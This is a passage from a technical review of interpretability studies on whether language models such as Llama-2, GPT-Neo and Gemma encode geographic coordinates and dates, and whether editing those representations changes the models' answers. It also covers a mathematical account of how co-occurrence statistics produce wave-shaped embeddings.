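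Random directions are a weak control, however. Activations vary much more along some directions than along others, and a random edit may fall mostly along directions that have little effect on later layers. A direction fitted to another property of cities, such as population, would be a stricter control.

An edit should also be specific. Changing a city's represented location should change the model's answers about its climate or its distance from Paris, but not about the year it was founded or the location of other cities. The effect should appear in the words the model predicts. Some researchers instead fit an additional classifier to the activations and measure how its answers change, but a classifier can respond to information that the model doesn't use.

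### Space and time neurons in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for signs that the models use these representations in individual neurons, the units of a multilayer perceptron. Roughly, a neuron multiplies the numbers in the residual stream by its input weights and adds up the products. The result determines how strongly it adds its output weights to the stream. Both sets of weights are as long as the residual stream activation, so researchers can compare them with a probe's weights.

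Researchers searched for neurons whose input or output weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a fitted probe. When they applied the weights of the closest matches to the saved activations, the results followed the true locations or dates for every kind of entity in the datasets. One neuron in Llama-2-7B, L19.3610 (neuron 3610 in layer 19), had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books.

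The model learned these weights by predicting the next token, without any coordinates or dates as targets, so Gurnee and Tegmark called the neurons very strong evidence that the model has learned and uses spatial and temporal features. But a neuron's activation can track release dates without the neuron being part of a timeline. For example, the neuron could respond to whatever distinguishes recent pop singles from older works. Gurnee and Tegmark also ran two kinds of intervention.

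In the first experiment, they gave the model prompts about a famous song, a film and a book in the form "[title] by [creator] was written in 19", so that the next token would be the digit for the decade. They set neuron L19.3610 to each of a range of values on every token and tracked the probabilities of the five most likely next tokens. Changing this neuron changed the predicted decade for all three works. For comparison, they did the same with neurons 0 to 8 in the same layer.

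The intervention changed the model's own words, and it changed the right kind of quantity. But the test covered only three works and one type of sentence, and its control group of nine neurons was small. It also does not show whether other outputs that depend on the date would change, such as which artists the model names as contemporaries.

In the second experiment, Gurnee and Tegmark set one neuron at a time to zero while the model processed Wikipedia articles about places and modern entertainment. They recorded the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token. For each neuron, they listed the ten contexts where the loss rose most.

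| Neuron set to zero | What the model had to predict in the ten contexts | Largest rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Space, L20.7573 | climate codes (7), temperatures (2), a month (1) | 2.11 |
| Space, L20.7423 | "Europe" (5), "Western" or "Southern" (2), others (3) | 1.97 |
| Time, L18.9387 | mostly titles of songs and albums from the early 1990s | 2.25 |
| Time, L19.3610 | mostly titles of songs and albums, and two dates | 1.08 |

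A rise of 2.11 means the probability of the correct token fell to about an eighth of its former value, and a rise of 1.08 means it fell to about a third.

The themes are too consistent to be accidental, but none of them requires coordinates. The climate codes are from the Köppen system, where "Aw" means tropical savanna and "Am" means tropical monsoon. The word "tropical" had already appeared in six of the seven climate contexts, so the model could infer the code from the description without knowing where the place was. The second neuron could be part of a label for Europe. L19.3610 shifted decades in the first experiment, but only two of its ten worst contexts were dates.

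The ten contexts were also selected for the largest damage, so they provide little evidence about a neuron's usual role. The tables give no average change in loss and no comparison with other neurons. However, Gurnee and Tegmark expected features to be spread over many neurons, in which case removing one neuron would understate how much the model relies on those features. They described the link to a broader world model as a conjecture. Neither experiment changed a place's represented location from one part of the world to another.

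### Editing cities in DeBERTa and GPT-Neo

In late 2023, Chen, Gan and colleagues responded in *More than Correlation* to the criticism that Gurnee and Tegmark had shown only a correlation. Chen's team used two models, DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion). They took cities from the 100 countries with the most entries in a public list and added the region to each name, as in "London, Ontario".

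Chen and colleagues began with representational similarity analysis, a neuroscience technique that compares two sets of distances. For each country, they ranked the other countries by geographic distance and by distance between activations, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. The average τ was between 0.20 and 0.21, depending on how they measured the distance between activations. This means that only about 60% of pairs were in the same order in both rankings, compared with 50% expected by chance. They did not consider this result robust.

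They then fitted linear and nonlinear probes for latitude and longitude. The nonlinear ones did better, unlike in Llama-2. To edit an activation h, they repeatedly changed it in the direction that most reduces the probe's error L:

h ← h − ∂L/∂h

For a linear probe with squared error, every step of the edit moves the activation parallel to the probe's weights. In the earlier Paris example, the latitude weights were (20, 8) and the activation was (2, 1), which gave an estimate of 48 degrees. Editing towards Buenos Aires, at −34.6 degrees, would move the activation in the direction (−20, −8) until it reached about (−1.56, −0.42).

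Chen and colleagues first tested their edits on a classifier they had trained to name a city's country from the model's last layer. When they edited each city's activation towards its true location, the classifier became more accurate. Its score for the correct country rose by an average of 0.122, a small but statistically significant change. Editing away from the true location lowered accuracy, and random noise had no effect.

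The researchers also edited the model's representation of Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores rose for Argentina and Brazil and fell for Japan, China and South Korea, but not by enough to change its answer. This was the closest they came to changing a city's location in the model. However, a probe direction that only separated Asia from South America would have the same effect.

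A larger problem is that the classifier is separate from the model. An edit in a middle layer can persist to the last layer because the residual stream is a running total. A classifier trained to distinguish countries will use anything in the last layer that differs between them, including latitude, whether or not the model uses it to predict words.

For that reason, the more important test used GPT-Neo's predictions. Chen and colleagues prompted it with a city's name followed by "is located in the country of", edited the activation of the city's last token in layer 12 over 80 steps, and compared the predicted next token with the correct country.

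| Edit | Accuracy | Correct country among top five | Score of correct country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards true location | +0.2 points | +0.4 points | +0.012 |
| Away from true location | −50 points | −70 points | −9.25 |

The researchers suggested that the gain was tiny because the model was already close to its best possible performance, and that the loss showed that the model relied on spatial information. But the edits away from the true location reduced accuracy to nearly zero, so accuracy must have started at around 50%. Moving cities to their true coordinates therefore corrected almost none of the wrong answers. If GPT-Neo chose the country by looking up a position on an internal map, the edit should have helped more.

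The large loss is also hard to interpret because edits towards and away from the target can differ in size. With a linear probe and squared error, each step towards the target removes a fixed fraction of the remaining error, while each step away adds the same fraction. If the fraction is 5%, 80 steps towards the target move the activation almost the full distance needed to remove the error. Taking 80 steps away multiplies the error by 1.05⁸⁰, or about 50, so the activation moves nearly 50 times as far. An edit that large could disrupt the model whatever the direction meant. Chen and colleagues described a random baseline for the classifier but not for GPT-Neo's own predictions, where a random edit of the same size would have helped to show whether the loss came from the edit's direction or its size.

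*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), a philosophical paper, raises a different objection. DeBERTa and GPT-Neo were trained only to predict text, not to give true answers, so the paper argues that researchers should not judge their success by the correct answers to geographical questions. If a model's training text consistently places a city in the wrong country, an edit towards the city's true position could make the model worse at predicting text. On this view, the unedited model's answers are a better standard.

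### Shifting Karl Popper's birth year

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, asked models for numbers such as a person's year of birth or a town's population, latitude or longitude. For each property, they took 1,000 well-known people or places and fitted a regression from the model's activation for the name to the number it gave, whether or not that number was correct.

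Their method, partial least squares, finds the directions in the activations that vary most closely with the answers. For table X of activations and list y of answers, both with their means subtracted, the first direction is

u = Xᵀy / ‖Xᵀy‖

For example, suppose a model gives birth years of 1880, 1900 and 1920 for three people whose activations are (1, 5), (2, 4) and (3, 5). The first number rises with the year, while the second is the same for the earliest and latest births. The formula gives u = (1, 0), which gives the second number no weight. Later directions account for what the earlier ones leave unexplained.

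Seven directions in Llama-2-13B's 5,120-dimensional activations were enough to predict the model's answers about birth years with an R² of 0.91. Across all the models tested, two to six directions usually captured nearly everything the regression could recover about a property.

Heinzerling and Inui then added multiples of one direction to the activations of names that they had not used for fitting. They edited five neighbouring layers at once, because later layers can partly undo a change made in only one. Without an edit, Llama-2-13B correctly answered that the philosopher Karl Popper was born in 1902. Along one of the birth-year directions, its answers were:

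| Size of edit | −1.0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year given | 1880 | 1882 | 1902 | 1929 | 1957 | 1968 | 2012 |

The answers rise steadily, although in jumps, along this direction, which was the fifth the method found. The first direction, which the regression ranks highest, gave 1619 for one negative edit and 1888 for a larger one. Edits for the German town of Zittau raised the model's population answer from 40,000 to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion, roughly the populations of China and the Earth and far too large for a town.

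Heinzerling and Inui measured the rank correlation between the size of the edit and the model's answer, using 100 people or places per property. It was 0.84 for birth year, 0.88 for elevation, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. The jump at the 180th meridian may lower the figure for longitude. Elevation was the hardest property to decode, with an R² of 0.43, while longitude reached at least 0.79. Decoding accuracy therefore seems a poor guide to how well edits can control the model's answer.

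Heinzerling and Inui also tested specificity by editing along the direction for one property and asking about another. In Llama-2-7B, the average correlation was 0.65 for the property they meant to change and 0.53 for the others. In the 13B model, the figures were 0.85 and 0.58. Some spillover is reasonable, since people born later usually die later, and the birth-year edit did shift the answers about death years, with a correlation of 0.68. But the spillover is large enough, especially in the smaller model, that part of the effect may come from a general direction for larger or smaller numbers, as they proposed themselves.

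These are the clearest early results showing that an edit along a decoded direction changes a model's answers in an orderly way. They are stronger evidence for dates than for locations. They also concern questions that ask directly for the number. A model could store birth years as sortable values to answer such questions without using them to work out, for example, which people could have met.

### Comparing two people or two places

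A question that asks for a comparison gets closer to that kind of use. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, asked yes-or-no questions such as whether the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo was born before Lionel Messi. The same partial least squares method gave them directions for birth year, death year and latitude in Llama-3-8B. They shifted only the second name in each question along the first direction and counted how often the answer changed:

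EI = (number of changed answers) / (number of questions)

The edits changed far more answers about birth and death years than edits along random directions did. The birth-year result also held in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The edits worked only in roughly the first half of the layers, perhaps because after that point attention has already passed on whatever the later layers need from the name.

The gap between the edits and the random directions was smaller for latitude, and El-Shangiti and colleagues concluded that the direction may not matter for this property. Even before the edits, Llama-3-8B's best accuracy on latitude comparisons was 56%, close to guessing, compared with about 75% for births and deaths. Yet the probes for latitude had an R² above 0.8, so the model's activations contained good information about latitude that it apparently could not use to determine which of two places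 was farther north.

Moving the second person's birth later should turn some answers from "no" to "yes" and none from "yes" to "no", but the measure EI counts both changes as successes. A sharper test would have counted only changes in the expected direction. The results also depended heavily on the size of the edit, which El-Shangiti and colleagues did not fully explore.

### Swapping one attribute of a city

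Adding a vector to an activation can produce values that no real text would. An alternative is to copy part of one name's activation into another's. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built around this idea, with questions about the country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone of 3,552 cities.

To test a candidate "continent" feature, they ran Llama-2-7B on a sentence about Tokyo and saved the value of the feature. They then ran it on "Paris is in the continent of" and replaced the value for Paris with the saved one. The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". But when they made the same swap in "People in Paris speak", the answer should still be "French". Huang and colleagues combined the two requirements into one score:

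Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Iso)

Cause is the share of questions about the chosen attribute whose answer changes to the other city's, and Iso is the share of questions about other attributes whose answer stays the same. If the swap changed the answer from Europe to Asia 80% of the time and left the other answers alone 60% of the time, the score would be the average of the two, 0.7. A method trained to meet both requirements at once scored highest among those compared, which included linear probes and principal components.

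RAVEL gives higher scores when attributes can be changed separately, but a model with an internal map might link some of them. If a model used a city's position to work out its time zone, changing the longitude should also change the time zone, and RAVEL would count that as a failure to isolate longitude. Huang and colleagues noted that two attributes might be inseparable in a model, and that this would reveal how its knowledge is structured.

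Later work with this benchmark has focused on categories. *MIB* (2025), a broader benchmark for interpretability methods, kept only the questions about country, continent and language. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (2024) tested whether features found by sparse autoencoders could be used to change the country the model assigns to a city without changing the continent. These are good tests of whether a model represents such categories separately, but they do not involve coordinates.

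Recent results suggest that features for places can also be unreliable controls, even when they match a concept well. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), researchers examined features selected for their ability to change a city's country, and tried to classify them by the geometric pattern of their effects on the output. The pattern was undefined for 4,760 of 7,715 features (62%) in one type of autoencoder, and for 38% and 43% in two others. Removing a feature for France, for example, might raise the probability of "Japan" in one sentence and of "Spanish" in another, or change only the grammar.

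In *Forecasting With LLMs* (2026), researchers fixed the values of sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 3 that they associated with reasoning about time, or with improper use of knowledge from after a forecast's date. They wanted to improve forecasts, so the experiment does not test whether the model places events on a timeline.

Not all studies of coordinates attempt an intervention. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports that a linear probe predicted the latitude and longitude of held-out Manhattan intersections with an R² of 0.988 for each. The paper states that it does not show that the model uses these coordinates. Its evidence that the model uses spatial information comes from a different feature, which it calls a goal compass.

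### Objects described in a prompt

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, had more success with positions that a prompt describes, as in "The cup is above the table". They added a direction for a spatial relation to the activations of a Llama-3.2 model just before it answered a question about where an object was. The answer matched the added relation in 446 of 600 cases, or 74.3%. The rate was 100% for "above", "below" and "left", but 5% for "behind".

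This concerns relations the model has just processed, not locations of places it learned about in training. And because the edit came immediately before the answer, it may have made the word "above" more likely without changing any representation of where the cup was.

### Moving one city

None of these experiments changed the position of a single city and then checked whether everything that depends on its position changed to match. Such an experiment could use Chicago and Denver. A researcher would edit the activation of "Chicago" until a probe placed it at Denver's coordinates, stopping halfway to ask the same questions. The halfway point is close to Lincoln, Nebraska. If the model used the coordinates, its answers about Chicago should be roughly as follows:

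| Position given to Chicago | Distance to Los Angeles | Distance to New York | Nearby city | Time zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 2,800 km | 1,150 km | Milwaukee | Central |
| Halfway | 2,070 km | 1,870 km | Lincoln | Central |
| Denver's | 1,340 km | 2,620 km | Denver | Mountain |

The distances should change gradually, and the time zone should change only once, near the western edge of Nebraska. The answers should also be consistent when the question starts from another city, such as whether Chicago or Minneapolis is closer to Milwaukee. The year of Chicago's founding, the name of its baseball team, and the distance between Los Angeles and New York should stay the same. Random edits of the same length, and edits along a direction for population, should not produce this pattern.

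The model would first have to answer these questions correctly without an edit. The latitude comparisons in Llama-3-8B suggest that small models might not, and a failed edit would then be weak evidence about whether the model has a map. Larger models might answer from memorised distances between pairs of cities, so the edit could fail even if the activations contain accurate coordinates.

The halfway point best distinguishes coordinates from labels. A model with only a label for each state could give the right answers at Denver's position by replacing Illinois with Colorado. Halfway, it would have a mixture of the two labels, which would not indicate Nebraska.

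## Why distance-dependent co-occurrence produces decodable coordinates, 2026

Altering activations can show whether a model uses the positions that a probe recovers, but not why the probe can recover them. Louwerse and Zwaan's explanation in 2009 was that writers mention neighbouring cities together. At the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Karkada and colleagues reported that, if so, word vectors would trace slow and fast waves across a map or timeline, and a linear probe could estimate a position by adding the waves together.

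### The assumption

The derivation starts from a claim about text:

P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × C(d)

P(i) and P(j) are the probabilities of two words, P(i, j) is the probability of finding them together, and C(d) is the ratio of P(i, j) to P(i)P(j), which depends only on the distance d between the two places or dates. If C is 3 for a distance of one month, January and February occur together three times as often as they would by chance, and so do June and July. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because moving both words the same distance along the calendar does not change C.

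Some words can still be much more common than others, since P(i) and P(j) allow for that. But the assumption rules out any association unrelated to distance. Gupta and colleagues found in 2015 that Mexican and Spanish cities have similar word vectors, which violates the assumption. Two nearby towns that are seldom mentioned together because a national border separates them would also violate it.

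Months come close to meeting the assumption. In English Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that the association between two months falls roughly exponentially with the interval between them. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, checked this on a separate sample of 17 million words from Wikipedia. The average association at each interval accounted for 87% of the variation among pairs of months.

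### From co-occurrence to word vectors

Karkada and colleagues use a table M with one row and one column per word. Its entries are close to PMI:

M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

The two measures differ mainly for strongly associated words, because M can never go above 2 or below −2.

| Actual co-occurrence ÷ chance | PMI | M |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
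| 2 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.64 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 1.96 |

Some of the same researchers had shown earlier that training a model like word2vec is approximately the same as finding the leading eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that keeps its proportions when multiplied by M. The factor by which M scales the list is its eigenvalue, which measures how strong that pattern is in M.

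An invented table for the four seasons shows how this works. Each entry depends only on how far apart two seasons are in the year:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Summer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Winter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

To multiply the list (1, 0, −1, 0) by the table, we multiply each row by the list, entry by entry, and add up the products. The result is (2, 0, −2, 0), so the list is an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 2. The lists (0, 1, 0, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) are also eigenvectors, with eigenvalues of 2 and 0. The list (1, 1, 1, 1) has an eigenvalue of 4, but its entries are the same for every season, so it disappears when we subtract the average vector, as researchers do before computing principal components.

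We scale each eigenvector to length 1 and multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue. A word's vector consists of its entries in these scaled eigenvectors. This gives (1, 0) for spring, (0, 1) for summer, (−1, 0) for autumn and (0, −1) for winter. The seasons lie on a circle in the right order, although the table contains only the strength of association between pairs.

### Why the patterns are waves

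The two lists that placed the seasons on a circle are the cosines and sines of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Any table with this symmetry on a loop has waves like these as its eigenvectors. Multiplying a list by the table replaces each word's number with a weighted sum of all the numbers, using the same pattern of weights centred on each word. A wave therefore keeps its length and changes only in height.

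How much taller depends on the length of the wave. The weights are largest for a word's neighbours. In a slow wave, neighbours have similar numbers that reinforce one another, while in a fast wave positive and negative numbers nearly cancel. If the entries of M fall off as e^(−d/σ), where σ is the distance over which they drop to 37% of their initial value, and positions on the loop run from −1 to 1, the eigenvalue of the wave with n cycles is proportional to

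2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)

When σ is half the length of the loop, the second wave is 27% as strong as the first and the third is 12% as strong, so the first principal components are the slowest waves. For months, the first two components form a circle, and the third bends it into a saddle.

### Adding waves to estimate a position

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector. If those numbers are waves, the probe can use an old result from Fourier analysis, which builds a straight line out of waves:

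x = (2/π) × [sin(πx) − ½ sin(2πx) + ⅓ sin(3πx) − …]

For a word at position 0.5, the first wave alone gives an estimate of 0.64. The first three waves give 0.42 and the first five give 0.55, so the estimates approach the true value from both sides.

Averaged over the whole loop, the wave with n cycles accounts for 6/(π²n²) of the variance in position. Each wave takes up two principal components, a sine and a cosine, as in the example of the seasons. The cosine doesn't help the probe, because it has the same value at equal distances on either side of the midpoint.

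| Waves | Principal components | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.94 |

The 0.61 is the same limit of 6/π² that applies when a probe has to read longitude from its cosine and sine.

Karkada and colleagues proved more generally that, in D dimensions, the share of variance that the best probe on r principal components leaves unexplained shrinks in proportion to r^(−1/D). Halving that share takes twice as many components on a one-dimensional loop and four times as many on a two-dimensional map. The map needs more because most of its waves run diagonally, and only those that run exactly north–south help with latitude. Including every wave of up to ten cycles takes 20 components in one dimension and about 314 in two, still far fewer than the 4,096 numbers in an activation of the smallest Llama-2 model.

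This result may explain why a probe on a few principal components can put places in roughly the right order, as Gurnee and Tegmark found. However, it concerns the best probe for a given set of words, scored on those same words, so it does not predict how well a probe does on words it was not fitted on.

### Timelines with ends

The calendar is a loop, but history is not. Karkada and colleagues treat a timeline with two ends separately, again assuming that the association between two dates falls off exponentially. The eigenvectors are still waves, although they no longer complete a whole number of cycles. The first one is sin(kx), where k satisfies

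k = π − arctan(σk)

If σ is half the length of the timeline, k is about 2.03. The wave then rises over the middle 77% of the timeline and bends back slightly towards each end.

This component alone predicts position with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.61 for the first wave on a loop. The loop's R² is lower because position jumps from 1 to −1 where the ends meet, and a probe needs many waves to approximate that jump. If the association fades faster, with σ at a twentieth of the timeline's length, the first component's R² drops to 0.75.

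The bend at the ends can also make a probe inaccurate beyond the years used to fit it. Suppose a timeline runs from 1700 to 2020, σ is half its length, and a researcher fits a probe to the first component using only the years 1780 to 1940. The probe would date 2020 to about 1938, and it would never give a date later than 1947. Leaving out years in the middle would not cause this problem, because the wave rises steadily there. This matches the earlier point that leaving out a century with neighbours on both sides is an easy test.

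### Historical years in Wikipedia

To test the predictions, Karkada and colleagues computed word vectors from 3.37 million English Wikipedia articles containing 2.7 billion words. They used the 25,000 most frequent words and counted co-occurrences within 16 words, giving more weight to closer pairs. The method treats "1953" as a single word, so the vectors can't reflect its digits.

Plots of pairs of principal components for the years 1700 to 2020 closely followed the predicted curves, with visible kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about the war years that they slightly break the symmetry.

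The derivation predicted the waves' lengths and relative strengths well, but usually not their absolute size. The simplified version assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, while the real table has about as many negative as positive ones. Karkada and colleagues give a weaker assumption that allows negative eigenvalues and leads to the same waves.

They also fitted linear probes to predict the year from the vectors for 1900 to 2020. In each of 100 trials, they fitted a probe on 60 randomly chosen years and tested it on another 60. As with cities, a random split is a lenient test. The training error fell with the number of components at about the predicted rate. The test error rose sharply near 60 components, where the probe has just enough weights to fit every training year exactly, and a penalty on large weights removed this peak.

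The language model Gemma 2 2B produced a similar curve when given prompts such as "In the year 1776". Gemma splits numbers into digits, so its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 also resemble one another, a pattern that the word vectors lacked. Numerical form and historical time both shape the activations.

### The 48 contiguous US states

States are not evenly spaced, so Karkada and colleagues could not solve the two-dimensional case with a formula. Instead, they built a table in which the association between two states falls with the distance between their centres, dropping to 37% over 20 degrees, or about 2,200 kilometres. They then computed its eigenvectors numerically. The strongest eigenvectors varied slowly across the country but were not perfect waves.

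They compared the results with the principal components of Wikipedia word vectors, Gemma 2 2B and EmbeddingGemma, a smaller model that turns a whole text into one vector. The component maps looked alike in all of them. For Gemma 2 2B, they left out the first component because it mainly separated one-token names from two-token names such as "West Virginia".

The evidence for US states is weaker than the evidence for years and months. Karkada and colleagues chose the distance curve by eye instead of fitting it to measured co-occurrences, though they report that the choice makes little difference to the patterns. They also judged the agreement by eye. Their prompts contained the phrase "The location of the US state", which may have made geography more prominent in the activations. The experiment did not measure how accurately a probe recovers latitude and longitude, so it can't show how much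 of Llama-2's R² of about 0.9 the waves explain.

Waves of this kind also appear in genetic data. In many species, nearby populations have similar gene frequencies. Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012), in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, noted that this similarity creates periodic shapes on maps of the data's principal components, and that geneticists can mistake these shapes for traces of particular migrations. Any data in which similarity falls with distance can produce such shapes, even if the system that generated the data does not use a map.

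### Stars on a sphere

The night sky is a useful further test because it has no edges. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, gave seven open models 25 prompts about each of 188 stars, constellations and other objects, such as "the closest constellation to X is". They placed the objects on a sphere and fitted linear probes to a few principal components, leaving out one object at a time. In all but one model, the best results reached an R² of 0.65 to 0.85 and a median error of 12 to 21 degrees. They asked whether co-occurrence could explain this, as Karkada and colleagues had proposed for other concepts.

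Storan and colleagues extended the mathematics to other symmetries. If the association between two objects depends only on the angle between them, the eigenvectors are waves on a sphere. The three that vary most slowly are a point's three coordinates on that sphere, so a probe for those coordinates needs only three components, while a probe for longitude must still fit the jump at 180°. In five of the seven models, the components were in the predicted order, with the slowest-varying waves first.

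Storan and colleagues measured how similarity between the language models' activations varies with angle. Waves follow from that pattern whatever caused it, so a resemblance to the predicted waves does not by itself show that the models' waves came from text. The researchers therefore looked for the same structure in astronomy books. In Mistral Large 2, one of the seven models, the average similarity at each angle accounted for about half of the variation in similarity between activations.

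Four of 24 books passed a test for a correlation between co-occurrence and position in the sky; about one would have passed by chance. Word vectors computed from these four books, which contain 131,000 tokens, predicted the objects' positions with an average cosine of 0.55 to the true positions, compared with 0.22 when the researchers shuffled the objects. The figures for Mistral Large 2 were 0.92 and 0.12. In a sample of Wikipedia 130 times as large, co-occurrence had almost no correlation with position, probably because most uses of the objects' names there have nothing to do with the sky.

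The experiment used books whose co-occurrences already follow the sky, which makes a good result more likely. It still shows that ordinary observing guides contain enough information to recover a rough sphere. From simulations, Storan and colleagues estimated that word vectors would need 32 to 64 times as much of this text to match the accuracy of Mistral Large 2, whose training data could plausibly include that much.

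### Removing every co-occurrence of two months

The circle of months does not come only from how often month names occur together. Karkada and colleagues set the entries of M for all pairs of months to zero, as if the months occurred together exactly as often as expected by chance, and then recomputed 1,000-dimensional vectors for the whole vocabulary. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the similarities between their vectors closely matched the erased co-occurrences. The researchers left "May" out when computing the principal components here because it is also a common verb.

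Karkada and colleagues attribute this to words such as "ski", "beach" and "hurricane", whose frequency also depends on the season. Suppose that texts divide equally into winter and summer ones, and that each word is more or less common than usual in each:

| | Winter texts | Summer texts |
|---|---|---|
| December | 1.8 times | 0.2 times |
| January | 1.8 times | 0.2 times |
| August | 0.2 times | 1.8 times |
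| ski | 1.5 times | 0.5 times |

If the words occur independently within each season, "December" and "ski" occur together ½ × (1.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 1.4 times as often as expected by chance. The ratio is also 1.4 for "January" and "ski", but 0.6 for "August" and "ski". If we erase the entry for "December" and "January", both words still have the same association with "ski", which is enough to give them similar vectors. "Tennessee" connects Memphis and Nashville in the same way in the earlier LSA example.

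In this account, the time of year is a latent variable, a hidden quantity that affects how often many words occur. Karkada and colleagues showed that, if each word has its own peak in the year and all the peaks have the same shape, the PMI of two words depends only on the time between their peaks. Translation symmetry then follows from the hidden variable and is not a separate assumption.

The hidden variable also explains why the circle survives when the co-occurrences between months are erased. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the erasure changes only 12 × 12 = 144 entries, however large the vocabulary is. With enough seasonal words, the change is too small to disturb the leading eigenvectors. The vectors must also be much shorter than the vocabulary, because vectors as long as the vocabulary can reproduce the full table, including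 the erased entries, whereas shorter ones keep only the strongest patterns.

To test this explanation, Karkada and colleagues computed vectors from a small table of only the months and some helper words, again with the month pairs erased. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to put the months in order, but the words "one" to "seventeen" were not. With the 100 most seasonal words the reconstruction was very good, and the error fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of helper words.

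Karkada and colleagues selected the seasonal words by comparing every word's vector with those of the months and using the months' known order, so the experiment tests whether seasonal words are sufficient, not whether the calendar emerges without guidance. The whole-vocabulary experiment involved no such selection.

This explanation builds on *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025), which derived word vectors from hidden attributes that take one of two values, such as singular and plural. Word analogies, such as "king" is to "queen" as "man" is to "woman", also still hold when researchers remove the sentences containing both words of a pair, such as "king" and "queen".

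### Why the invented cities needed direct co-occurrence

These results are consistent with the finding of Avery and colleagues that standard methods could draw a map only if nearby cities occurred together more often than distant ones. When every pair of their invented cities occurred together equally often, the association between cities was the same at every distance, so slow waves were no stronger than fast ones. Their texts also contained no words tied to particular parts of the map that could have supplied the missing information, as "ski" and "beach" do for the months.

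Ordinary text contains such words, for example the names of rivers and states. Karkada and colleagues expect the same argument to hold for geography, but they removed co-occurrences only for months. Nobody has shown that a map of cities still forms after every text window containing two city names is removed, though the argument makes it plausible.

### What the derivation leaves out

The proofs apply to static word vectors. Karkada and colleagues give two reasons for extending them to language models. The principal components look similar in both, and other studies have found that language models learn simple statistics about pairs of tokens before more complicated ones, which may build on the simple ones. Storan and colleagues acknowledge that applying their version to activations relies on an empirical premise, not a theorem.

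The derivation also leaves out context. The static vector for "May" lies off the circle because it mixes the month with the verb. When Gemma 2 2B is given the prompt "The month of the year is May", its representation of "May" moves back towards the circle over successive layers, a process the derivation does not describe. The derivation also treats each name as a single word, so it does not describe how a model combines the tokens of a name such as "St. Peter's Basilica".

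The account explains where the geometry comes from, but not whether a model uses it. Karkada and colleagues cite research in which models use circular representations for arithmetic with months and curved ones to decide where to break a line of text. Those findings concern other tasks, and Karkada and colleagues did not alter any activations in their own study.

A model can give accurate coordinates for objects in the night sky even when probes decode their positions poorly. Berdnikov and Liokumovich's probes did worst on gpt-oss-120b, but when the researchers asked the model for coordinates and let it reason first, it placed more than 70% of the objects within one degree of their true positions. The other models that could reason did similarly well, though even the best probes had median errors of at least 12 degrees. Berdnikov and Liokumovich left open the question of what function the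 sphere serves in the models.

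## How much static word vectors recover without a language model, 2026

The waves that Karkada and colleagues derived explain why word vectors contain coordinates. They don't predict how accurately a probe can locate places from the vectors of their names, or how much better a language model does on the same names. Earlier studies could not answer these questions either. Liétard and colleagues compared word2vec with small transformers and found little difference. Gurnee and Tegmark used far larger models but no word vectors, and remarked that earlier work on word statistics had covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations.

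In 2026, Barenholtz made the missing comparison between language models and static word vectors. In the latest version of his paper, from 6 October, he repeats published tests that decoded place, time, pain and emotion from language models, using static vectors instead.

### The same names with word vectors

Barenholtz used the world places and historical figures that Gurnee and Tegmark had released, with the same split into training and test names and the same kind of ridge probe. The input for each name was 300 numbers, the average of its words' static vectors from GloVe, Word2Vec or fastText, instead of the 4,096 activations of Llama-2-7B. Depending on the method, 85 to 92% of the place names and 97 to 98% of the people's names contained at least one word with a vector.

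To check that his probes matched the published ones, Barenholtz also fitted them to Llama-2-7B and the older Pythia-2.8B. The table gives R² on the test names. The word-vector scores cover only names that have a vector.

| Input to the probe | Place coordinates | Year of death |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| fastText | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.74 | 0.70 |
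| Llama-2-7B | 0.87 | 0.78 |

Averaged word vectors account for roughly half the variance in both quantities. Spelling alone did about as well in Garg's regressions, with an R² of about 0.6 for both. The comparison is loose, because Garg allowed nonlinear methods and Barenholtz left out names without vectors. But it suggests that averaged word vectors are a weak baseline, and that some of their accuracy may come from the language a name belongs to.

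On names with a GloVe vector, Llama-2-7B's R² was 0.28 to 0.41 higher than GloVe's, and Pythia's was 0.21 to 0.29 higher. Names from the same country are not independent evidence, so Barenholtz recalculated these differences many times on random selections of whole countries or centuries. All the 95% intervals were above zero.

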